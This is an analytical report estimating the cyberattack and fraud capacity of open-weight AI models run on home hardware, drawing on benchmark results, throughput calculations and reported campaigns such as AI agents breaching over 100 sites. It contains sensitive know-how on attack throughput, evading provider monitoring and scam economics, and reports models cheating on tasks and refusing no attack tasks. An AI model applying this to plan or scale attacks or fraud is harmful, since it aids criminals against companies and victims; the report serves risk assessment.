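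Several organisations have tested GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic conclude that it can build complete, working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) on its own. They compare it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders five months earlier. Vonk summarises the results in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026). On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never succeeded.

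Vonk points out that Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but others have also found a large improvement. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind the best American models.

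ExploitBench scores can be confusing because testers count different things:

| Tester | What the score counts | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | partial progress | 21% | – | – | 57% |
| UK AISI / CAISI | partial progress | 24% | 32% | – | – |
| Zhipu's model card | partial progress, three runs combined | 24% | 32% | 54% | 78% |
| CAISI, September, from Vonk | partial progress, best of three attempts | – | – | 61% | 100% |
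| Anthropic, from Vonk | complete exploits per attempt | – | – | 12% | 14% |

GLM-5.3 scored 61% or 12% on the same benchmark, depending on the method. The 12% figure is the relevant one for estimating capacity, which depends on the chance that one attempt fully succeeds. Kimi K3 scored 32% for partial progress but did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit on any of the 41 flaws.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular first saw this kind of performance in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, which suggests that open-weight models lag closed ones by about eight months on this test.

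In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source software, Irregular found that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. Tests on public code can therefore overstate how well a model would do against private software it has never seen.

Refusals did little to lower any of these scores. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and AISI reports that safeguards barely affected its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The estimates below therefore include no deduction for refusals.

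### One attack on a 512 GB desktop

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 each need about 424 GB of memory at 4 bits, including scaling factors, which leaves about 88 GB of the largest Mac Studio's 512 GB for the cache and everything else. Vonk's statement that GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware is true of the full-precision files but not of a 4-bit copy.

The calculation below is this report's own and rests on these assumptions:

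- The machine writes 40 tokens per second. This is three quarters of the limit of 53 that step two calculated for GLM-5.
- It reads 300 fresh tokens per second. By the formula in step two, the older M3 Ultra chip could read at most 325 with a model of this kind.
- Of the 100 million tokens, 5% are fresh input, 2% are generated and 93% come from the cache.
- Tools respond instantly, and the 4-bit copy is as capable as the version that evaluators tested.

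Reading 5 million tokens at 300 per second takes 4.6 hours, and writing 2 million at 40 per second takes 13.9 hours, so the run takes about 18.5 hours. If the machine had to process all 100 million tokens at 40 per second, it would need 29 days. The table shows how the time changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Time per run | Runs per year |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens processed at 40 per second | 29 days | 13 |
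| No cache, so 98 million tokens read at 300 per second | 4.4 days | 84 |
| Central case | 18.5 hours | 474 |
| Central case, but writing at 20 per second | 32 hours | 270 |

The 29-day figure is too high even for a machine without a cache, because it uses the writing speed for reading too, and reading is faster. But the writing speed of 40 tokens per second may itself be too high for GLM-5.3, because an agent deep into an attack has a long context. In the M5 Ultra test from step two, a long context slowed even a smaller DeepSeek model to 28 tokens per second.

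### What the price of a run shows

AISI's cost figures provide a check on the assumed mix of tokens, because companies charge much less for cached input than for fresh input or output. Anthropic's list prices for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are $5 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. A run would have cost $500 if all 100 million tokens had been fresh input, compared with AISI's figure of $85.

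That price, $85, covers at most 7.8 million fresh tokens if the model wrote nothing, or 1.4 million generated tokens if it read nothing new. The desktop would take 7.2 hours to read 7.8 million tokens and 9.9 hours to write 1.4 million. Any mixture that costs $85 falls between those times, so by this calculation, a run with the same mix of tokens as Opus would take the desktop 7 to 10 hours.

DeepSeek's price of $1.19 for a run also suggests that its model doesn't write most of the tokens. Even at the efficiency of the best server test described in step two, writing 100 million tokens with the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B would use about $3 of electricity.

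The central case of 18.5 hours is therefore much closer to the truth than 29 days, and may even be too long. It still seems a sensible choice for GLM-5.3, because open-weight models often produce more text than closed ones for the same task.

Saving money is also a poor reason to run attacks at home. Spread over two years, the Mac's price comes to about $31 a day, so each 18.5-hour run uses about $24 of hardware even if the machine runs constantly. That is less than the $46 that AISI estimates for GLM-5.2 on a hosted service, but about 20 times the price of a run with DeepSeek. The main advantage of a local machine for an attacker is that no provider monitors its use.

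### How many attacks would succeed

The best estimate is that GLM-5.2 would complete no attacks on The Last Ones. It completed none of its ten runs, although ten failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 26%. The model gets about a third of the way through in roughly the time a human expert would take to finish the whole attack.

GLM-5.3 should do better, but AISI and CAISI have not published a result for it on this network. If it succeeded as often as Kimi K3, once in ten runs, the desktop would complete about 47 attacks a year, or one every eight days. In the 29-day case, it would complete one every nine or ten months.

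Ten attempts is a very small sample, so one success is compatible with true success rates from about 0.3% to 45%. That range would mean between one and about 210 completed attacks a year. The success rate is therefore more uncertain than the speed.

Exploit development allows a better estimate, because Zhipu tested GLM-5.3 on 869 tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark. According to the *GLM-5.3* model card, the model solved 105 of them with two hours per task and 130 with six hours. Zhipu adjusted the time limits to each model's usual speed on hosted services, which is 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3.

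At that speed, two hours is enough to write 828,000 tokens. A desktop that writes 40 tokens per second would need 5.75 hours to write that many, so it could make about four attempts a day. With a success rate of 12%, it would build one working exploit every two days on average. Under the longer time limit, each attempt would take more than 17 hours and the success rate would rise only to 15%, so the desktop would need almost five days per exploit.

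These are probably upper estimates. The Mac reads input more slowly than a data-centre server, and CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at only 9.4% on the same benchmark.

Adjusting for speed also changes how GLM-5.3 compares with Kimi K3. With two hours per task, Kimi K3 solved 36 tasks, but it runs at 40 tokens per second, so it had about a third as many tokens as GLM-5.3. With six hours and 864,000 tokens, it solved 70. Much of the apparent difference in skill came from Kimi K3's lower speed, and GLM-5.3 would likewise solve fewer tasks if a home user ran it slowly and kept the two-hour limit.

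### A model that fits on one card

Far more people own a gaming card than a 512 GB desktop. The AISI and CAISI assessments include no model small enough to run on a gaming card, so the success rate for such models has to be a guess within a range.

Consumer hardware is fast enough for repeated cyberattack attempts. Suppose an RTX 5090 runs Qwen3.8-27B, reading 1,600 tokens per second and writing 60, both below the limits in step two. With the token mix of the central case, it would process 100 million tokens in about 10 hours, faster than the Mac. An attempt of 2.5 million tokens, AISI's limit for a narrow task, would take 15 minutes, so the card could make about 95 attempts a day.

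In step one, we estimated that single-card models are about ten months behind the frontier. If that lag also holds for cyber skills, the best of them now match the leading closed models of February 2026. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 at about the level of Opus 4.6, which came out that month. We therefore use GLM-5.2's 39% on CAISI's security puzzles as the upper end of the range for single-card models' success rate, and guess 10% for the lower end. A card would then solve between 10 and 37 such puzzles a day, if 2.5 million tokens are enough for each attempt.

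The range for larger attacks starts at zero and probably doesn't go much higher. A single-card model as good as GLM-5.2 would still stall about a third of the way through The Last Ones. Anthropic's tests also suggest that an attacker with a gaming card would struggle, since neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 solved any of the 100 tasks on which GLM-5.3 scored 4%.

Single-card models may be further behind in cyber skills than in general ability. GLM-5.3 often relied on memorized code, and a model with 27 billion parameters can store much less code than one with 753 billion.

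Some attackers might get more from a small machine by switching between models. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, tested open-weight models on ten simulated break-ins with 5 or 25 million tokens each. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker overall than GLM-5.1, but it approached the scenarios differently, so the two together could do more than either alone. A second model with different weaknesses may solve tasks that the first fails on every retry, and adding it requires only more disk space. However, these were large models, and small ones may share more weaknesses.

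### Whether a slow agent is dangerous

One working exploit every two days, or one completed network attack a week, could be a lot or very little, depending on what an attacker can do with each success.

People who consider this local capacity large argue that an attacker needs to succeed only once. An exploit is software, so its owner can copy it, use it against many victims or sell it. If 10,000 computers have the same flaw, taking two days instead of two hours to build the exploit delays the attack but doesn't reduce the number of victims. They therefore consider tasks per day the wrong measure and ask instead whether the model can do the task at all.

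Anthropic's sessions with GLM-5.3 support this argument. According to Vonk, a researcher had the model work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack from a known Chrome flaw with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, at a cost of $20.40. On a home machine ten times slower, the Flash run would still take less than four days.

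But ExploitBench starts from known flaws that already have fixes. An exploit for such a flaw works on fewer targets as people install the fix, so a slow machine uses up part of the time in which the attack would work. This delay matters little if most users take weeks to update, but a great deal if their software updates itself overnight. Exploits for unknown flaws stay useful for longer, but a professional security researcher led the session in which GLM-5.3 found such flaws, and its success rate is unknown.

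The argument also applies only to attacks that an attacker can reuse. Breaking into one company's network depends on how that company has set up its computers. The break-in may be worth money, but the attacker has to redo most of the work for the next company, so the number of attempts per day matters.

People who consider the threat small point out that The Last Ones has no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also gives the attacker a foothold at the start, and its designers made sure that a path to the goal exists. UK AISI / CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's one success only that the model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has access. Slowness may also put an agent at a disadvantage, because an 18.5-hour run gives a security team most of a day to notice it.

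We don't know how much defenders would reduce the success rate. If they stopped nine attacks in ten, the desktop's 47 completed attacks a year would fall to about five. At that rate, a criminal might prefer other methods, but a single successful attack could still shut down a hospital.

### A real campaign at $50 per breach

*How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters story from October 2026, describes a real campaign that partly tests both arguments. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched a Chinese-speaking hacker use AI agents against e-commerce websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The hacker wrote fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions and left nearly all the work to the agents. In about three weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more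 than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. Fagerland estimates that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 per successful breach.

Only about 8% of the attempts succeeded, and a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, somewhat longer than the desktop's 18.5-hour run. Slow agents can therefore succeed against real websites, and the results of simulated tests are not due only to the lack of defenders.

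The campaign gives less support to the idea that a few successes are enough. The hacker breached more than 100 sites by attacking more than 1,200, not by reusing one success. If failed attempts also took 23 hours, about 55 agents must have been running at any one time. A desktop running one agent would have attacked 22 sites in those three weeks and, at the same success rate, breached about two.

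By the same calculation, a desktop running one agent all year would breach about 32 sites. Each attempt would use up about $29 of the machine's value, so each breach would cost about $350, seven times what the hacker's tokens cost. Running four agents at once might lower the cost per breach to about $135, if the Mac gained as much from batching as the DGX Spark did in step three. These figures assume that GLM-5.3 at 4 bits would succeed as often as the hacker's models, which nobody has tested.

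The story doesn't report where the models ran. The campaign appeared to use both DeepSeek and Claude Code. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, and Claude Code can work with other companies' models, as in imec's test, so the models could have run on private hardware. The number of agents and the token estimate make hosted services much more likely than a home computer, but not certain. If the models ran on hosted services, the providers' monitoring failed to stop the campaign before it reached 100 companies.

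It is also hard to estimate how long one home machine would have taken to process the same tokens, because the two kinds of model differ so much in price. At the average prices in AISI's runs, $5,000 buys about 6 billion tokens from Opus or 420 billion from DeepSeek. With the central mix, the desktop would need 45 days to process 6 billion tokens and almost nine years to process 420 billion.

It is unclear how much damage the breaches caused. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Deere said it had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the home appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. The hacker broke into public websites, some of them separate from the companies' main systems, which is different from taking over the kind of network that The Last Ones simulates.

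Other recent cases were more harmful, but they don't show attackers relying on home machines either. The same story describes extortionists who used Cursor, a commercial coding tool, to break into seven organisations, and criminals who breached 25 companies in a series of agent-driven attacks and stole at least 600,000 credit card records. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined an attacker who had set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models in one coding tool but used it for only two sessions.

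Attackers who can use a hosted service, including through hijacked or resold accounts, have little reason to run models on a slower, more expensive machine at home. That could change if providers became much better at catching them. An attacker with a 512 GB desktop could then still try to break into about one website a day, or build an exploit every few days, and no company could cut off their access.

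## What local capacity implies for fraud and influence campaigns

Fraud and political influence campaigns consist mostly of short, ordinary messages, and even a small model can write a convincing email. A home machine can therefore do much more of the work in these campaigns than in breaking into networks, which takes rare skill. Other limits stop a campaign long before it runs out of computing power.

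### Puri's simulated campaigns

Puri based the size of most of the simulated campaigns on real cases. The phishing campaign is based on a 2015 attack on the networking company Ubiquiti, in which criminals posing as employees asked colleagues to transfer money, causing losses of over $46 million. The botnet is based on 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets about the Brexit referendum. The image campaign is based on DeepNude, an app that turned ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Criminals use such images for extortion. For voice-cloning fraud, Puri simulated a single exchange in a live phone call.

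| Campaign | Simulated output | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing at one company | 2,500–25,000 emails of 100–500 tokens, and two images | 15–30 days |
| Political botnet | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens | 15–30 days |
| Fake images | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |
| Cloned voice | one spoken reply of 10–30 tokens | 1–2 seconds |

Puri broke each campaign into steps that process text, images or audio and measured the computation and memory traffic of each step on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre processor. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeated the calculation many times, using random values from the ranges in the table and model sizes of 2 to 30 billion parameters. Puri kept the middle 95% of the results, then extended the range tenfold at the top to allow for background research and hidden reasoning, and tenfold at the bottom to allow for more efficient software.

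A large fraction of the resulting ranges fell within the capacity of one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip. The capacity of ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, exceeded the upper bound for every campaign.

Measurements on gaming cards support this for text. The largest phishing campaign in the table needs 12.5 million tokens, or about ten per second over 15 days. In tests by Knoop and Holtmann, two RTX 5090s running Gemma3-27B generated 631 tokens per second when requests were short. At that rate, we calculate that they could generate the whole campaign in five and a half hours.

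The phone call is harder because the machine has to reply right away instead of spreading the work over two weeks. An RTX 5090 running Qwen3-8B typically started to answer within a tenth of a second, even with 32 short requests at once. With Gemma3-27B and four requests of 8,000 tokens, the typical wait was about six seconds, long enough for the person on the phone to notice. A single card can therefore handle live calls with a small model, but is likely to be slow when handling several long ones with a large model.

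### Does the result hold for agents?

The simulation assumes that models under 30 billion parameters write well enough for fraud and influence campaigns. Puri's evidence is partly indirect. One study found that models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. For phishing, Puri cites a test of Claude 3.5, a closed model, and notes that several small open-weight models have since overtaken it in a ranking based on users' votes. A model whose answers users prefer isn't necessarily better at deceiving people. Still, the assumption looks safer now than it did in January, because models that run on a single graphics card have improved a lot.

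The simulation also measures only generation. An agent that researches each target has to read web pages and plan its steps, which may take far more than ten times the computation of writing the email. The illustrative agent from step three takes ten minutes to read 300,000 fresh tokens and write 30,000, so running it once for each of Ubiquiti's roughly 1,000 employees would take a week. Puri's conclusion still holds for a campaign against one company, but researching 100,000 people would take the same machine almost two years.

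A more serious gap is that Puri assumes the phishing attacker already controls the necessary corporate email accounts. Getting those accounts may well be the hardest part of the crime, and the simulation includes no computation for it.

Puri also argues that even if limits on computing power kept campaigns small, "scale doesn't always translate clearly to impact", since the Brexit botnet needed only 50,000 to 100,000 posts and may have influenced a major political event. This is a good argument against relying on hardware limits, although nobody has established how much the posts changed the vote. The small number of posts also suggests that local AI adds little to such a campaign. Ten people writing one post a minute, eight hours a day, could produce 65,000 posts in two weeks, though they would still need the 13,000 accounts.

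### A ceiling on conversations

Much of the most damaging fraud involves long conversations. In romance-baiting, a scammer spends weeks befriending someone online and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They also built an AI agent to test how well a model could do the chatting.

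Their agent wrote messages of 10 to 30 words, and the sample conversations they generated for a separate test ran for a week at 30 to 50 turns a day. If the scammer writes half of the turns, he generates between 2,800 and 4,700 tokens in that week, so 5,000 generated tokens cover about a week of chat.

In Knoop and Holtmann's agentic test, an RTX 5090 running Qwen3-8B wrote 1,683 tokens per second, or 145 million tokens a day, enough for about 29,000 such conversations. Almost all the test conditions favoured high output. The model has only 8 billion parameters, and its reasoning mode was off. The card had 64 requests waiting at all times, whereas real people sleep and take hours to reply. The test also allowed up to 512 tokens of output for every 2,000 tokens of input, but a chat message is only about 27 tokens long.

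When messages are short, the model reads far more text than it writes. A card that serves thousands of people can't keep all their caches in memory, so for each message it must reprocess the persona, a summary of earlier days and the latest messages. If this takes 2,000 tokens per message, a conversation of 185 messages requires reading 370,000 tokens to write 5,000. The last column of the table includes this reading, but it is only a rough estimate because we calculated it from the combined reading and writing speeds in the same tests.

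| Model on one RTX 5090 | Input per request in the test | Tokens written per second | Conversations per day, writing only | Conversations per day, with reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2,000 | 1,683 | 29,000 | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8,000 | 411 | 7,100 | 1,600 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8,000 | 320 | 5,500 | 1,250 |
| Gemma3-27B | 8,000 | 98–112 | 1,700–1,900 | 400 |

The most realistic ceiling is about 400 conversations a day, because the evidence that a model can keep up a friendship for a week comes from larger models. Gressel and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and GPT-4o. If the lag of about ten months from step one applies to conversation, the best models that run on a single card caught up with Claude 3.7 Sonnet around the end of 2025. Those models have 27 to 35 billion parameters, and we know of no such evidence for a model with 8 billion.

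Even at 400 new conversations a day, each lasting a week, the card would have 2,800 under way at any time. Gressel and colleagues examined one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of whom found targets and built up their trust. If each of those 260 or so workers kept 30 conversations going, the division would have had 7,800, about as many as three cards could handle. Real scams can last for months, but this reduces the number of new conversations for workers and cards alike, so the comparison still holds.

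### How often people respond

Researchers can't steal from their participants, so they measure earlier steps, such as clicking a link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 101 people in four groups (*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*). Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran a much larger field experiment (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*). Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers emails written by GPT-4o and asked what they would do (*Engineered Persuasion*). Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat with one human and one AI partner for a week, without telling them that one was an AI. Each partner then asked them to install a harmless app.

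| What people did | Number of people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link in an email | 101 | 12% in the control group, 54% for human experts, 54% for AI alone, 56% for AI with human help |
| Clicked a link in an email | 7,700 | personalised emails 2.4 times as effective |
| Said they would click | 180 | odds 28% higher with each level of personal detail |
| Installed an app after a week of chat | 22 | 46% for the AI, 18% for the human |

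*AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the institute of some of the researchers, gives the figure of 2.4 and also describes the emails as three times as effective as generic ones. The experiment is the strongest evidence in the table because of its size. The 54% in the first row is much less certain because each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 70%.

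The chat experiment has the most alarming result but also the weakest design. The difference between 46% and 18% amounts to about six people. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and the human and model partners recommended different apps. Installing a free app also asks much less of someone than sending a stranger their savings. The study shows that a model can win a stranger's trust over a week, but the 46% is not a conversion rate for fraud, so multiplying it by the ceiling would not give a meaningful estimate of the number of victims.

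Personal details help a fraudulent email only when they are correct. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, the odds of intending to click were roughly twice as high for the most personal emails as for the least personal, but mistakes made people suspicious. The participants had supplied the details themselves, including a colleague's name and a shared project, whereas a fraudster has to find them. The automated tool that Heiding and colleagues tested built an accurate profile in 88% of cases, so about one target in eight might receive an email containing an error.

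### What runs out before computation

Operators would probably run out of accounts before they run out of computing capacity. According to Gressel and colleagues, scammers often set up profiles with bought identities that cost $70 to $100 each. If a platform closed each profile after 20 conversations (an invented figure), an operator starting 400 conversations a day would need 20 new profiles. Those would cost $1,400 to $2,000 a day, compared with about $10 a day for the RTX 5090, including electricity.

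Reaching new people is the next difficulty. CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* reports the Consumer Reports finding in its title. Most Americans therefore already receive such messages, and another million will mostly go to people who have seen many before. Operators also drop most targets early because those people have little money, reply too rarely or ask too many questions. Adding graphics cards doesn't increase the number of people who are wealthy, lonely and trusting.

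At 400 conversations a day, one card would start 146,000 a year. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI received about 453,000 online fraud complaints that year. Three cards could therefore hold almost as many week-long conversations in a year as there were complaints, although most conversations would not produce a victim and many victims never complain.

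The final stage still depends on people. All the insiders described handing trusting victims over to senior staff, who persuade them to invest and deal with their doubts. If one conversation in a hundred reached this stage, a card running a 27-billion-parameter model would produce four victims a day. At the most favourable ceiling of 29,000 conversations, it would produce 290 a day, far too many for the 40 or so managers in the Myanmar division, who also ran the fake websites and laundered the money.

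Banks, platforms and police stop some of the rest. Apetrei (2026), in *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report*, describes a survey by the credit company Experian in which nearly one person in five had lost money to online fraud in the past year, and 15% reported an attempt that was stopped before they lost any money. The Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* announces the seizure of 503 scam websites and a freeze on $700 million in cryptocurrency. That is less than 1% of the $75 billion that Gressel and colleagues report passed through scam-linked accounts in four years. Collecting payment is a real obstacle for scammers, but it does not yet limit them tightly.

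Local models could make scam gangs less vulnerable to police raids. The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026) describes raids that dismantled at least nine centres. Police can find a compound with hundreds of workers much more easily than a few computers in a flat. If raids become the main threat to these gangs, replacing workers with machines will become more attractive, whatever the machines cost.

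### Why scammers still use hosted models

All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam in which AI did all the chatting. They said the main reason was that trafficked workers cost less than a model.

Our figures suggest that this reason has weakened. A week-long conversation costs about 2.5 cents on an RTX 5090 running a 27-billion-parameter model. At the January 2026 prices that Knoop and Holtmann list, the same conversation would cost about 2 cents with the cheap hosted model GPT-5 nano and $2 with Claude Opus 4.5, ignoring discounts for cached input. A scammer therefore doesn't need a graphics card to get a cheap model.

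Escaping a provider's monitoring seems less valuable for romance-baiting fraud than for cyberattacks, because the conversations look harmless. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting dialogues through three content filters. OpenAI's filter flagged the most, 18.8%, but none of its flags were for the scam. Providers can also investigate accounts, which this test didn't cover, so monitoring may work better than the result suggests, though it hasn't yet driven romance-baiting gangs to local models.

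However, managers told workers to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. That fear makes sense for a hosted service but not for a downloaded copy that sends no data back, and many of the best models that run on a single graphics card are Chinese.

### Reported losses

The FBI's report for 2025 was its first to count AI-related fraud separately. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of $893 million, out of more than a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses overall. That is about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The average AI-related loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints, perhaps because AI is more common in investment fraud. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the AI-related losses to investment scams, which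 cost $8.6 billion altogether.

SecureWorld calls the $893 million a minimum, and the FBI also warns that it may be too low. The chat experiment supports them, because participants trusted the AI partner as a person, and 20 of the 22 could pick it out only after the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI. Most real victims are never told this, so they can't report that AI deceived them. The figure may also include some scams that didn't use AI, since a victim might mention AI because the fake investment was in an AI company.

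Even total losses are uncertain. Fraud losses reported to the US Federal Trade Commission reached $15.9 billion in 2025, up 27% from 2024 according to Apetrei, while Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) cites estimates above $500 billion a year. Nor can we tell from complaints how much of the damage came from home machines, because victims have no way to know where a model ran.

### Volume and quality

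In cyberattacks, extra attempts help little if the model lacks the skill to complete one. Small models already write well enough for mass fraud, and doubling a graphics card's speed would add few victims because most gangs couldn't follow up on all the conversations one card can already support. A more persuasive model would add some victims, but the gang would still need accounts, targets with money and a way to get paid. Measures that make those harder to obtain affect fraud with local and hosted models equally, whereas a provider's monitoring doesn't reach local models.

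Fraud against a single company falls between the two. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, recorded $3 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025, the kind of fraud that Ubiquiti suffered. One convincing exchange with the right employee can be worth millions, so quality matters more than volume. The attacker also needs to know who approves payments and often needs access to a real email account, which may require hacking first. A local model's usefulness for the most profitable frauds may therefore depend on the same scarce hacking skill that limits its cyberattacks.

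## From one machine to many, and whether the limit binds

By the earlier estimates, AI agents running on a 512 GB desktop could break into about 32 websites a year, and agents running on one RTX 5090 could start 400 scam conversations a day. Extending these figures to all the world's machines requires knowing how many there are and how many of their owners would misuse them. Attackers may also have little reason to own a machine, since they can rent, buy or steal access to somebody else's.

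### From one card to the installed base

The best public evidence on home graphics cards is Valve's monthly survey of users of Steam, its PC gaming platform. Valve publishes percentages but not the number of machines. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) reports that 2.32% of the machines surveyed in November 2026 had a 24 GB card and 17.07% had a 16 GB card.

The 16 GB figure is unreliable. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) reports a share of 17.7%, down 9.28 points in one month, although the survey's list of individual cards shows no such change. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, suspects a sampling error or a change in how Steam detects memory. The earlier, higher figures may also be wrong. When the share reached 25.9% in the summer, HotHardware attributed it to a quirk of the survey, because older and cheaper cards dominate on Steam.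 TechRadar (2026) puts the share in August 2025 at 6.8%. The true share could plausibly be between 7% and 27%.

To convert the survey's percentages into numbers of machines, we assume that it represents 100 million computers. This is a round number chosen for convenience, and all the results below scale with it. Under this assumption, there are 2.3 million 24 GB cards and 7 to 27 million 16 GB cards. The survey misses people who bought a card for AI work and don't play games. We also can't use it to count 512 GB Macs, and Apple doesn't publish sales by memory size.

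The next table applies the earlier estimates for a 27-billion-parameter model to increasingly large groups of machines. The tasks are the illustrative ones from step three, with a success rate of one in three. We assume that a 24 GB card does half the work of an RTX 5090, since it has a little over half the bandwidth, and that a complete computer with an RTX 5090 costs $8,000.

| Scale | Hardware | Cost | Tasks completed per day | Week-long conversations started per day |
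|---|---|---|---|---|
| One card | RTX 5090 | $6,500 | 100 | 400 |
| An individual's rig | Four RTX 5090s | $26,000, cards only | 400 | 1,600 |
| A funded group | 125 computers with one RTX 5090 each | $1 million | 12,500 | 50,000 |
| Installed base | 2.3 million 24 GB cards | already paid for | 116 million | 464 million |

At the power use measured in step two, 125 computers would draw about 62 kW around the clock, more than an ordinary house's supply can carry. A group running that many would need commercial premises, which would make it easier to find.

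The last row is strictly an upper limit on capacity. At 464 million conversations a day, the cards could start one with every person on Earth in under three weeks. No criminal controls more than a tiny part of this capacity, so the share of owners who misuse their machines matters more than the total.

### How much depends on the share of misuse

Nobody has measured this share. The table shows how many illustrative tasks criminals would complete per day on 24 GB cards under different assumptions about the share and the hours of use.

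| Owners who misuse their card | Machines | One hour a day | Eight hours a day | All day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23,200 | 48,000 | 387,000 | 1.16 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,320 | 4,800 | 39,000 | 116,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 232 | 480 | 3,900 | 11,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 23 | 48 | 390 | 1,160 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | 5 | 39 | 116 |

The largest result is 240,000 times the smallest. The hardware calculation is typically off by only about a factor of five, so better speed tests would hardly narrow the range.

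Account bans give a very rough idea of the share of users who are malicious. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. If Claude had 20 million users in that period (our assumption), that is about one user in 24,000. The true share was higher, because the study covers only some of the banned accounts and no provider catches everyone. People who buy a 24 GB card may also differ from people who open a Claude account. Still, one in 10,000 seems a more sensible starting point than one in 100.

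Uncertainty about the share may not matter much for fraud. If only one in 100,000 owners of 24 GB cards ran theirs all day for romance scams, those 23 cards could start 1.7 million conversations a year. That is almost four times the number of online fraud complaints the FBI received in 2025, and probably more than limits on accounts and targets would allow.

For network attacks, the share of owners who are attackers matters a great deal because few people own the necessary machine. If 10,000 desktops with 512 GB exist worldwide and one owner in 10,000 is an attacker, the expected number of attackers is one. A single criminal who decides to buy such a desktop would double that number. An average over all owners therefore isn't much use here, and it makes more sense to ask what one determined buyer could do.

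### Why home machines can't easily pool their power

Owners might try to combine their cards to run a model too large for any one card. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, would need at least 44 RTX 5090s just to hold its weights at 4 bits. If those cards were in 44 different homes, the connections between them would be the bottleneck.

If each card holds a slice of the model's layers, the first card does its part of the calculation for a token and sends the result to the next card, and so on down the chain. The results are small enough for an ordinary home connection, but with a delay of 30 milliseconds per trip, 44 trips take 1.3 seconds. The model can't begin the next token until it has finished this one, so an agent would get about 0.76 tokens per second even if the cards calculated instantly. Writing the 2 million tokens of the attack in the cyber section would take a month, compared with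 14 hours on a 512 GB desktop running GLM-5.3.

Splitting each layer gained little even inside one computer, as step two showed, and splitting it between machines is worse. A model with 64 layers needs at least 64 exchanges per token, which take about two seconds at 30 milliseconds each.

Reliability is also a problem. If each home machine is available 95% of the time, all 44 are available together only about 10% of the time. Spare machines would help, but they add cost and require more coordination.

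The chain is less impractical for many agents than for one. While one card works on the first agent's token, another can work on a second agent's, so the group's total throughput could be respectable. Speculative decoding would also help by sending several guessed tokens on each trip through the chain. But each agent would still be slow, which matters for a long attack because its steps have to happen in order.

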